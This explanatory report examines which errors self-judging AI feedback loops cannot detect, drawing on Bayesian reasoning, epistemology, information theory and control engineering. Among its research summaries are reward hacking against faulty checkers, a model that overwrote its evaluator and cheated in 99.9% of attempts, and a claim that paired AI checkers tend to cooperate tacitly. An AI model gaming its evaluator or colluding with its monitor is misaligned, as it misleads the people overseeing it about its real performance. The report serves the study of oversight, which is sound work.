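# Alignment without external feedback: which errors a self-judging system cannot detect

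## The parts of a feedback loop, and what makes a check external

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Much of that effort relies on feedback, in which a system produces something, someone or something judges it, and the system changes in response. People can judge the output, but models are faster and cheaper. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call one language model checking another "a default instrument of AI oversight". Sometimes the judge is a copy of the model it judges, which raises the question of which mistakes it can find.

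Suppose a student marks their own practice history exam using an answer key copied from their notes, which wrongly date the Battle of Hastings to 1067 instead of 1066. If the student accidentally writes 1076, they will find the slip when they check the key. If they write 1067, they will mark it correct every time they repeat the exam. A careful student could still catch this error without consulting another source if the notes dated William the Conqueror's coronation, which followed the battle, to December 1066, because the two dates contradict each other. But if the notes also put the coronation in 1067, the dates are consistent and the student cannot detect the mistake from the notes alone.

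### Target, standard and correction

A feedback loop has five parts. The *system* is whatever acts, here the student. The *target* is what the system should achieve or get right, here the true dates. The *standard* is the rule, model or procedure used to judge the system, and it may differ from the target, as the answer key does. The *comparison* checks the system's output against the standard, not directly against the target, and the *correction* changes the system to reduce the difference.

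Control engineers work with the same parts. A University of Illinois course describes the comparison in a car's cruise control as desired speed minus measured speed, so the car's real speed enters the comparison only through the sensor. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) treats "closed loop control" as another name for feedback. For self-judging AI, this report uses *closed loop* more narrowly, to mean a cycle of acting, judging and correcting in which every judgment comes from the system itself. The student's loop is closed in this sense, but the car's is not, because its speed sensor responds to the car's motion whatever the controller computes.

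### Where a judge enters the training of a language model

A language model first learns to predict text through *pretraining*, which uses an enormous body of writing to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the next token, a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue a passage but answers questions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a raw model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produces George W. Bush, then continues with a senator, an executive order and stray web-page text. Further training on sample questions and answers teaches it the format. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

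A program can produce the reward for a sum by comparing the answer with a key, or for code by running tests. No program can do that for an essay or for advice, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them, or they have a language model do the scoring. A *judge* is a model that scores or compares answers. *Verifier* is the broader term for any person, program or model that accepts or rejects a model's output. Gorbett and colleagues note that judges are also used outside reinforcement learning, to filter pretraining text, grade benchmarks (the standard tests of what models can do) and monitor models in use.

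Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective", which in feedback-loop terms means a standard that stands in for the target. The two can diverge during training. In the experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with one common type of judge earned steadily higher rewards from it, while their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge began to fall. The gold-standard judge also stood in for the target, but training did not optimise against it.

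### Noise, bias and the order of detecting and correcting

If you weigh the same bag of flour ten times on a kitchen scale, the readings will vary. This variation is *noise*, error that differs from case to case and averages out. If the scale also reads 20 grams heavy every time, that is *bias*, error that goes in the same direction across cases. Averaging the ten readings reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) makes much the same distinction in its official vocabulary of measurement, between a random component of error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements and a systematic one that stays constant or varies predictably.

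Judges behave like scales in this respect, and adding more of them helps only as far as they err differently. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a panel of *k* evaluators who average their scores. If the biases of any two evaluators correlate at ρ, and σ² is the variance of one evaluator's bias, the variance left in the panel's average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the expression approaches zero as the panel grows, but with any positive ρ it can never fall below ρσ². Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators trained so similarly that ρ is 0.9. Averaging reduces their noise, which the model treats as independent, to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, but it reduces their bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging does not reduce any bias that all the evaluators share. These figures follow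 from the model's assumptions and not from measurements of a real panel, but the arithmetic holds for any average of correlated errors.

Random and systematic errors in a checker affect training differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on long decimal sums, where they could compute the right answer exactly, and deliberately corrupted the checker that supplied the reward. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final result about the same. A checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain keyword did far more harm. When the keyword was "Certainly", training stalled at a mediocre level. When it was "python", the models began writing code-like text with arbitrary numbers as results, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers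 in one format only delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. However, in one of the experiments they review, a model collapsed when random flips reached 30%.

Anyone who knows about the 20 grams can subtract them. The JCGM notes that the size and cause of a systematic error may be unknown, and that a correction can compensate only for the known part. Detection is therefore a separate step from correction and has to come first. For language models, it also seems to be the harder step. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises earlier research on models that revise their own answers, and identifies the main bottleneck as finding the mistake rather than fixing it.

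### External to which error?

Researchers usually sort feedback by where it comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) counts feedback as external if it comes from humans, other models, tools or knowledge sources, and calls revision without any of these "intrinsic self-correction". This distinction works for setting up an experiment, but it is a misleading guide to which errors a check will catch, because a source outside the system can still make the same errors as the system.

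If the student borrows notes that a classmate wrote independently, comparing the two sets will reveal any slip the student made in writing. But if the teacher misspoke and gave the whole class 1067, both sets will have the wrong year, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The classmate's notes are therefore an external check on the student's slips, but not on the teacher's mistake.

An *external check* is a signal about the target whose errors do not depend on the system's own errors, and which the system cannot alter. "External" describes a relation between a check and a particular error. A mistake that the system and its checker both make is a *shared error*, wherever the checker is located. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, gives the example of a worker model and a judge model that agree because both rely on one stale source.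 On that account, a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the worker did not use.

Even a formal proof checker is an external check on only some errors. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, will reject a proof with a gap however persuasive the argument sounds. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem somebody meant to solve. A model that misreads a problem, formalizes its misreading and proves it correctly will pass. Such mismatches occur in practice. An audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics, which Gupta and Joshi cite, found thousands of defects, including statements that were vacuously true and statements that nobody could prove.

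The condition about altering the check matters just as much. A student with a pencil and access to the answer key does not need to learn any history. Gupta and Joshi's review includes an experiment in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end the model was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of its tasks. (What else a check needs, and how much of it is enough, is a separate matter.)

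### Three ways to close the loop

A loop can close through the reward. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a self-rewarding method in which a model writes an answer, scores it from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria, and then trains on the scored examples. A *majority-vote reward* uses no explicit scoring. The model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for the answers that match its most frequent one. Either method can reward a mistake that the model makes regularly.

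A feedback loop can also close through the training data, when a model writes text that it or its successor will learn from. Mistakes in that text become examples to imitate, even if nothing is scored. If the model also picks which of its texts to keep, it needs a way to tell good from bad, and *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that a system in this position has no criterion of its own for doing so.

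The loop can also close through evaluation, when a model grades its own test results or reports on its own conduct. Here an error need not change the model, but it gives a falsely good result to the people who decide whether to release the model.

Developers can combine these. Few real loops are closed from the start, because pretraining text comes largely from people. Even a model that judges only itself therefore starts with a good deal of second-hand information about the target, most of it right.

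### The claim in two forms

The strong claim about closed loops is that they cannot detect any of their own errors from inside. Some papers come close to asserting this. *Survival is the Only Reward* holds that self-referring systems without an external constraint "cannot reliably validate outputs", and that adding a second model as a checker would probably help little, since such pairs tend to begin cooperating tacitly. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) holds that reflection improves reliability only when it is accompanied by verification through tests, human feedback or formal proof. A section of *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) is titled "Self-Evaluation Provides Zero Information".

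Wang's theorem is narrower than the heading. It concerns *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It shows that, in the worst case, no method can rule out badly miscalibrated confidence without correct answers to compare against. A model's confidence may still help to pick out its wrong answers, and in Wang's own data it can. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, the confidence of three models rose with their accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss an error in their own output but catch the same error when it is presented as someone else's, which means they already had the knowledge needed to find it.

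The limited form is compatible with all of this. A closed loop can find contradictions, noise and errors that its parts do not share, but it cannot find a shared error that is also *consistent*, meaning that it contradicts none of the system's other answers. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of a model that judges two claims, that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger. If it accepts both, anyone can see that it has made an error without doing any arithmetic. If it accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller", its answers are as consistent with each other as the correct answers would be. A second model that makes the same choice adds a vote but no information. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about a whole panel of judges, where low disagreement is evidence that the judges are consistent with one another but certifies nothing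 about whether they are correct.

The strong form is easier to refute, since one well-controlled case of a model finding its own mistake without outside help would be enough. The limited form would fail only if a closed loop exposed an error that all its parts shared and that contradicted nothing. A short proof shows that this cannot happen without outside information or an assumption about how the judges err. The proof does not establish how many of a real model's mistakes are of this kind, which only measurement can show.

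## Why a standard cannot reveal its own mistakes

### Two worlds with the same marks

Suppose the student who marks practice exams from their own notes wonders whether the notes are correct. Imagine two worlds in which the notes are identical and date the Battle of Hastings to 1067. In the first world, the battle took place in 1067, and the other dates are also right. In the second, it took place in 1066, and the teacher gave the class dates that were one year too late for every event of the period. Shifting every date by a year preserves the order of events and the gaps between them, so the notes are internally consistent in both worlds.

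A student who marks their own history exam against their notes can't tell whether the notes have the right dates. The student and the notes could be exactly the same in two worlds where the events of the eleventh century happened on different dates. Marking the exam, rereading the notes or reciting the dates from memory would give the same result in both worlds, even if the notes were right in one and wrong in the other.

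Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows how far the passed checks should reassure the student. It is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | notes sound) / P(evidence | notes biased)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is if the notes are sound with how probable it is if they are wrong. If the student starts out 80% sure that the notes are sound, the odds are 4 to 1. A passed self-check is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Even after a thousand passed checks, the student should still be 80% sure. Failed checks can show the student how careless they are, but they don't change these odds either, because a student who slips on one question in ten does so whether or not the notes are sound.

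The number of checks is irrelevant only because the ratio is exactly 1. Suppose instead that biased notes would fail one self-check in a hundred, independently each time, while sound notes never fail. The chance that biased notes pass a thousand checks is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so passing them all raises the odds that the notes are sound above 90,000 to 1. Repeated checks in a closed loop can therefore provide strong evidence about any fault that sometimes causes a check to fail.

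In practice, doubt about a standard usually covers both kinds of fault. The student's 20% doubt might consist of 15 points for notes whose errors create a contradiction somewhere and 5 points for notes that are wrong but consistent. A thorough search that finds no contradiction rules out the 15 points and raises the student's confidence from 80% to 80/85, or about 94%. Further searching can't raise it more, because the odds of sound notes against consistently wrong ones remain 16 to 1. Someone who assumes that mistaken notes nearly always contradict themselves can reasonably treat a clean search as strong evidence that the notes are sound, but the search doesn't test that assumption.

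Checking a source outside the loop even once can change the student's confidence in the notes. Suppose an encyclopedia would disagree with biased notes 90% of the time and with sound notes 5% of the time. If the student is 80% confident that the notes are sound, one disagreement lowers that confidence to about 18%, while one agreement raises it to about 97%.

A model that grades its own answers cannot detect errors in its grading standard from those grades alone. Suppose it scores long answers above short ones. Long answers might serve its users better, or the users might prefer two sentences. If the model's weights are the same in both cases, its answers, its scores and the reasons it gives for them will be the same too, so they cannot show which case is true. The model did learn from text that people wrote, and people with other preferences would have written different text, so its initial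 confidence in the standard may be well founded. But judging more of its own answers gives it no grounds for greater confidence. The argument also applies to systems that don't use language. A controller with a biased temperature sensor holds a room at the wrong temperature while its readings match the target.

### The newspaper and the fuel gauge

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considers a person who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. If the person has no way to test whether the picture is correct, it cannot confirm their memory of the departure time. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its contents are true.

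Extra copies of the same newspaper would reveal a smudged digit, since a smudge on one copy is unlikely to be on the next, but they cannot reveal a reporter's mistake, which appears in every copy. Wittgenstein asked the more radical question of whether a purely private rule can be correct or incorrect at all. The two-worlds argument depends only on the weaker point about evidence.

The fuel gauge example comes from Jonathan Vogel, who introduced it in 2000 as an objection to *reliabilism*. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified just in case a reliable process formed it. Vogel's driver, Roxanne, has a working gauge but has never checked whether it works. One morning she correctly sees that it reads "full", and so believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right. She does the same on many other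 days and concludes from the unbroken record that the gauge is reliable. Each step used a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified, even though she never compared the gauge with anything else, such as a dipstick. Philosophers call this way of reasoning *bootstrapping*.

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, applies the same test to his own colour vision. Somebody across the room holds up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he believes it is red and notes that his colour vision worked. After enough cards, he infers that his colour vision is reliable. He argues that this is absurd because he knew before the first card that every trial would come out in his favour, and a result he could count on in advance cannot confirm anything. The favourable result has a probability of 1 in both worlds, whether or not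 his colour vision works.

Cohen allows one exception. Colours did not seem to flicker or change during the test, though they might have, and this is some evidence of good vision. But if red things always looked green to him, there is no reason to expect that he would notice anything odd. The student's results follow the same pattern, rising from 80% to 94% and then stopping.

Most of the dispute concerns where the reasoning goes wrong. Vogel proposed banning the use of a rule to support the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen replies with a case in which an oracle tells someone that their colour vision is reliable if it ever works *n* times in a row. Vogel's diagnosis allows this person to believe that it has worked *n* times, but the ban stops them from concluding that it is reliable, even though this follows deductively from things they justifiably believe. Jonathan Weisberg proposed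 a broader rule, which blocks a conclusion reached through an intermediate step when the original premises do not support it directly. A card's looking red is no evidence of good colour vision, so the rule stops the bootstrapping. According to Cohen, it also has the odd result that a person could know that a card looks red and is red without being able to know that its apparent colour matches its real one.

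Reliabilists can reply by defending some of this reasoning. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, is mostly optimistic about justifying claims that a source of belief is reliable, despite the circularity. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban on bootstrapping is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism from Vogel's objection. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, examines attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge outright and finds them unsatisfactory.

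If the reliabilist is right and Roxanne is justified whenever her gauge works, then she is justified in the world where it works but not in the world where it doesn't, even though she follows the same steps and reaches the same conclusion in both. That may be a good theory of justification, but it doesn't help someone find out which world they are in. A developer deciding whether to trust a self-graded model has the same problem.

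A coherentist would answer that no belief gets tested alone. In 2002 Cohen defended a version he calls holism, on which a person becomes justified in trusting perception in general and particular perceptions at the same time, but he now considers the attempt a failure. The coherentist is still partly right. Roxanne also remembers when she last filled up, and she would notice if the engine died with the needle at half. Those facts could expose a bad gauge because they give her information about the tank that doesn't come through the gauge. Coherence checks improve the accuracy of language models in some settings in the same way, to the extent that the answers being compared go wrong in different ways.

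Cohen's own solution is that the card test contains no false step. Before seeing any card, he can suppose that it will look red, infer from this that it will be red, and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. So any reason he has to trust his eyes is available before the test begins, and the test tells him only which colours the cards are. He makes the same point about a reader who already knows that a newspaper is reliable. Without opening it, she can name its first sentence "Bill" and infer that Bill is true. When she opens the paper and reads Bill, she gains no further reason to trust the second sentence.

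Whether anyone is entitled to that initial trust is a hard question, and Cohen can say only that the correctness of such basic inferences is a necessary truth about rationality. But his result agrees with the arithmetic, in which the 80% was there at the start and the self-checks did not change it.

### How much a loop can know

The argument also has a general form in information theory. The *mutual information* I(X; P) measures, in bits, how much knowing P reduces uncertainty about X on average. A true-or-false question with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty. A source that answers such questions correctly 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits per question. If a second model copies those answers and flips 5% of them at random, it will be right 86% of the time and supply about 0.42 bits. Copying, sorting or reworking the first source's answers cannot raise the figure above 0.53,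 because processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else (the *data processing inequality*).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. Let X be the capability that the model is trying to acquire, and P_t its parameters in round *t*. The model generates training data Q_t from P_t, and training turns P_t and Q_t into new parameters P_{t+1}. Both steps may involve chance, such as random sampling, but they use no signal about X apart from what P_t already contains. Then

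I(X; P_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; P_t, Q_t) = I(X; P_t).

The equality holds because Q_t is produced from P_t using only independent random draws, so having both tells you no more about X than having P_t alone. The inequality on the left is the data processing inequality applied to training. It holds for every method of generating and training that meets the assumption, and so for any number of rounds. The two worlds are a special case in which X is the world the student is in. Everything in the loop is the same in both worlds, so it carries zero bits about X, and no amount of processing can increase that.

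Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the same limit and add a term for an outside signal S. Writing Z_t for the state of the model, they get

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The last term measures only the information S gives about X beyond what the model already has. A signal that repeats what the model already has, like a second copy of the same newspaper, adds nothing to this term.

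Li and colleagues include frozen judges, which do not change along with the model, among their examples of outside signals. A frozen copy of the model from before training can stop drift by restoring information the model has since lost. But calling it an outside signal is misleading for biases that the model had before training. The later model and the frozen judge both descend from the same starting parameters, so both have those biases, and by the same inequality the two together can never contain more information about X than those parameters did.

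Li and colleagues also describe a case of drift from work still in progress, though they give no figures. A judge had to infer what a user wanted from a conversation and decide whether a response complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, each time in a fresh context, while keeping the responses fixed. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it was rejecting nearly everything, although each critique looked plausible when read alone. They call the collapse "invisible from within the loop". That is true if each round starts fresh. If the old verdicts were kept, comparing them with the new ones would reveal that two versions of the judge disagreed about the same response, so at least one was wrong, but not which one.

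A system can hold nearly all the relevant information and still be wrong about everything, because mutual information does not measure whether answers are right. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 true-or-false questions, and its answers are either all right or all wrong, with even odds. The answers carry 999 of the 1,000 bits of information about the truth, and the missing bit is whether to reverse them all. Studying the answers cannot supply that bit, but a single answer from somebody who knows can. Real biases are rarely this uniform.

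### What computation can still improve

The inequality limits how much information a system can have about the target, but the system can still make better use of the information it has. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. A system that does this computation improves its answer without receiving any new information.

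Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, have a small example that puts numbers on this. A list of *n* positions contains a single 1, and the rest are zeros. The list as a whole tells you exactly where the 1 is. A searcher who has inspected only *b* positions has, on average,

log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*)

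bits of information about the location. With 1,024 positions the full answer is worth 10 bits. Inspecting a quarter of the list yields about 2.8 bits on average, and inspecting half yields 5.5. The list never changed, and the searcher stayed under the ceiling of 10 bits throughout.

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on questions it had written itself, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. The training loop contained no correct answers from outside, so on their analysis the improvement came from information the model already had. The data processing inequality does not prove that self-training cannot help. Wang and colleagues note that this limit does not describe how a model uses its information or when that information runs out.

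The inequality also doesn't specify which way a loop should move. Zenil and colleagues consider a successor R that trains only to imitate its predecessor Q. Its average loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where the first term measures the unpredictability of Q's output and the second measures how far R departs from Q. Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when R equals Q. Perfect imitation therefore changes nothing, so the loop needs a criterion for preferring one output to another if it is to improve. If that criterion is the system's own standard, extra computation will bring the system closer to that standard. Whether it also brings the system closer to the target depends on how well the standard agrees with the target, which the loop cannot check.

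### What a judge cannot see

So far the standard has been wrong about things the judge could observe. A judge can also fail because it can't tell two different things apart. Suppose one pupil simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and another crosses out the 6 in each number. Both get 1/4. A judge that checks only final answers gives both full marks, and if its marks are the reward, training will encourage crossing out digits as much as dividing.

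*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this observation. A judge's perception divides everything the judge might receive into cells, which are groups whose members the judge cannot tell apart. This division is the judge's *partition*. Anything the judge computes from its perception, including a score, a verdict or a report on itself, must be the same for every member of a cell, because the calculation has the same input. For the judge of final answers, both pupils' work falls into the cell "1/4", so no scoring rule can separate them.

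A different question might expose the mistake. Given 16/62, the pupil who crosses out sixes will answer 1/2, and a judge with the right answer will catch it. A varied exam can therefore expose a good deal of bad reasoning even when nobody reads the working, but not reasoning that happens to give the right answer to every question.

Mahran calls a test *gradable* by a judge if any two questions that look the same to the judge have the same acceptable replies. On any other test, the judge must wrongly accept or reject some reply. He proves that an examinee that can tell apart all the inputs its judge can tell apart can distinguish inputs well enough to pass every test the judge can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply. The judge can expose a gap in what the examinee can distinguish only if it can tell apart some pair of inputs that the examinee confuses.

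When a model evaluates itself with the same access to the material, examinee and evaluator draw the same distinctions, so there is no pair of inputs that the evaluator can tell apart and the examinee cannot. The model may still find mistakes in how it uses the distinctions it draws, but it cannot discover through its own exam a distinction that it fails to draw. Asking it about its blind spots does not help either, since its report will be the same whichever of the two confused inputs it has just seen. Mahran notes one way around this, which is to place the two inputs side by side. Together they make a third input, which the theory does not prevent the model from reading differently.

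By the same reasoning, adding a judge helps only if it separates some pair that none of the existing judges separates. Nine more judges of final answers will not tell the two pupils apart, but one judge that reads the working will. Several judges that miss different distinctions can together detect more than the best of them alone.

The theory does not fully describe actual models. Mahran assumes that the same input always produces the same reply, treating any random choice as part of the input, and that nothing carries over from one test to the next. Real models may also partly blur two inputs instead of merging them completely. A judge may see a difference and still judge it wrongly, for example by reading every line of the working and preferring the crossed-out sixes. The partition argument covers only errors that the judge cannot see, while the two-worlds argument also covers errors that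 it sees and approves of.

### Gödel, Löb, Rice and the halting problem

Several famous theorems sound as though they prove that no system can verify itself. They are true and important, but they concern something else.

The *halting problem* is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program exists. If one did, someone could write another program that runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

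In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes ordinary arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list, then there are statements it can neither prove nor refute. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that it can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The system therefore cannot certify in general that its own proofs are trustworthy.

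In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's and Gödel's results to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of every sufficiently general AI system. He extends the argument to self-modifying systems, for which no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. He also argues that finite hardware does not remove the problem. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out any procedure that lists all the statements true in every finite structure, so a guarantee across all finite configurations is also impossible.

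These limits apply to external checks as well as self-checks. Rice's theorem applies to a separate supervisor program just as it does to a program inspecting itself, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general system inherits the same undecidability. The student's difficulty is different, because an encyclopedia solves it. If undecidability were what kept a closed loop from finding its biases, an external check would face the same obstacle.

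The theorems also concern procedures that must work for every program or every statement. They don't rule out proofs about one particular program, and programmers produce such proofs. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that a safety property of one fixed, finite structure is decidable, though checking it may be impractical. If the student's notes held only two dates, a computer could examine them completely in a moment, but they still wouldn't show whether the battle took place in 1066.

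Results about computational difficulty differ from the two-worlds argument in a similar way. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers a system whose rules contain ambiguous words. "Helpful" might mean doing what users request or serving their best interests, and "honest" might mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. Some readings of one word rule out readings of another. If each word has two readings, three words give eight combinations and thirty give more than a billion. Young proves that deciding whether a consistent reading exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An unlimited computer could find a consistent reading if one exists, but the people who wrote the rules might have meant a different one.

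In ordinary logic, anything can be derived from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove that it is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency is therefore poor evidence that it is consistent. This would be true even if Gödel's theorem about consistency, the result closest to the present subject, were wrong and consistent systems could prove their own consistency too. The theorem does provide an example of an error that never leads to a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, one can add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to it, and the resulting system will still be consistent.

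## How a biased sensor misleads a controller

Control engineers can calculate exactly how much harm a biased measurement does. Suppose a household thermostat is set to 20 °C, but its thermometer reads 2 degrees high. The thermostat uses *integral control*, which keeps raising the heater's output while the reading is below 20 and lowering it while the reading is above 20. The output can settle only when the reading is exactly 20.

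A thermostat is set to 20 °C, but its thermometer reads 2 °C too high. If the room starts at 20 °C, the thermometer reads 22 °C, so the thermostat reduces the heat until the reading falls to 20 °C. The room is then at 18 °C, but the thermostat's log shows a brief error at the start and zero error from then on.

Feedback also returns the room to the wrong temperature after a disturbance. If someone opens a window and the room cools to 15 °C, the thermostat brings it back to 18. If a cold occupant plugs in an electric heater and warms the room to 20, the reading rises to 22 and the thermostat cuts its own heat until the room is at 18 again.

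A simple model of the room makes this precise. Let x be the room's temperature, u the heater's output and y the reading. Then

x′ = −ax + bu + w

y = x + d

where x′ is the rate at which the temperature changes, a describes how fast heat leaks out, and b how strongly the heater warms the room. The constant w is the heat load, meaning the steady effect of everything else, including the air outdoors, and d is the thermometer's bias. Integral control sets u′ = k(20 − y), with k positive. The heater's output stops changing only when y = 20, which means x = 20 − d. With d = 2 the room settles at 18 °C, whatever the values of a, b, k and w.

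### Why stronger feedback does not help

The effect of feedback depends on the *loop gain* L, which measures how strongly an error in the reading changes the temperature once the controller has responded. The *sensitivity function* S = 1/(1 + L) is the share of a disturbance that remains after feedback has acted on it. The *complementary sensitivity function* T = L/(1 + L) is the share of a sensor error that reaches the room. If v is the temperature the room would have with the heater off, then

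x = T(20 − d) + Sv.

*Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, points out that S + T = 1, so no controller can make both small at the same frequency. Under integral control, a constant error makes the heater's output grow without limit, so the loop gain is infinite for constant signals, which have zero frequency. Therefore S(0) = 0 and T(0) = 1. The table shows how a 5-degree drop in outdoor temperature and a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high each affect the room at different gains.

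| Loop gain for constant signals | S | T | Cooling from the weather | Cooling from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1 | 0 | 5.0 °C | 0 °C |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Infinite (integral control) | 0 | 1 | 0 °C | 2.0 °C |

Engineers can usually accept this trade-off because disturbances tend to be slow and measurement noise tends to be fast. They make the gain high for slow signals and low for fast ones. Suppose the room loses heat at a = 0.5 per hour, and the integral controller responds as quickly as it can without overshooting. A thermometer error that swings 2 degrees up and down every hour would change the room's temperature by only about 0.003 degrees. Dahleh and colleagues note that designers rarely need to suppress disturbances and sensor errors at the same frequency. A constant bias is an exception because it has zero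 frequency, where the design relies on the sensor most.

The controller's log can't reveal the bias either. Lanari's *Control basics II* distinguishes the error that enters the controller (the setpoint minus the reading) from the true tracking error (the setpoint minus the actual output). A sensor bias d contributes −Sd to the logged error and, by the general formula in *Control Theory Tutorial*, Td to the true error. Since S + T = 1, the two errors always differ by d. Raising the gain therefore shrinks the bias's contribution to the logged error while bringing its contribution to the true error closer to d.

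### When the readings could reveal the bias

An engineer who studies the readings over a long period, or experiments with the heater, can determine the thermometer's bias only if it is *observable*. In control theory, a quantity is observable if the readings and the known inputs are enough to determine it. Whether the bias is observable depends on what else the engineer knows.

Suppose a, b and u are known, but x, w and d are not. Add 1 to the room's temperature, subtract 1 from the bias and add a to the heat load. The reading stays the same, because (x + 1) + (d − 1) = x + d. The room's rate of change stays the same too:

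−a(x + 1) + bu + (w + a) = −ax + bu + w.

The two rooms therefore give identical readings at every later moment, whatever the heater does, and the bias is unobservable.

For example, let a = 0.5 and b = 1, and suppose the only heat source besides the heater is outdoor air at 10 °C, so that w = 5. With the biased thermometer, the room settles at 18 °C, with a reading of 20 and a heater output of 4. A second room has a perfect thermometer, a true temperature of 20 °C and outdoor air at 12 °C, so that w = 6. Its reading is also 20 and its heater output is also 4. If the engineer turns both heaters off, the rooms cool to 10 °C and 12 °C, and both thermometers show 12. The two rooms correspond to the student's two worlds.

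The readings do fix two combinations of the unknowns. In this example they show that x + d = 20 and w + 0.5d = 6. One more piece of information would be enough. If the engineer knows that w is 5, the shift from one room to the other is no longer possible, and the temperature follows from the equation for the room:

x = (bu + w − y′)/a = (4 + 5 − 0)/0.5 = 18.

The bias must then be 2. A room at 20 °C would need a heater output of 5 in this weather, and the heater is supplying only 4.

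This works only if a is not zero. A room that lost no heat would warm and cool in the same way at any temperature, so the controller could not work out the temperature even if it knew the heat load exactly. If a is small but not zero, the estimate is poor, because an error of e in the heat load becomes an error of e/a in the estimated temperature.

A trusted model of the room can thus serve as a second reference, even with only one thermometer in the room. But the model is only as independent as the information in it. Suppose the engineer gets the heat load from an outdoor thermometer of the same make, which also reads 2 degrees high. It shows 12 °C instead of 10, so the engineer calculates w as 6, and the equation gives a room temperature of exactly 20, which implies no bias. The heater's output depends on the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so a bias that both thermometers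 share cancels out.

Even rough knowledge of w can help. If the engineer knows only that w lies between 4.5 and 5.5, the room must be between 17 °C and 19 °C, so the thermometer must be reading high. Aircraft have a similar problem, because wind and sensor faults can affect the same readings. Wan and Keviczky (2018), in *Real-Time Fault-Tolerant Moving Horizon Air Data Estimation for the RECONFIGURE benchmark*, used limits on the wind, taken from weather or flight conditions, to make their method more sensitive to faults.

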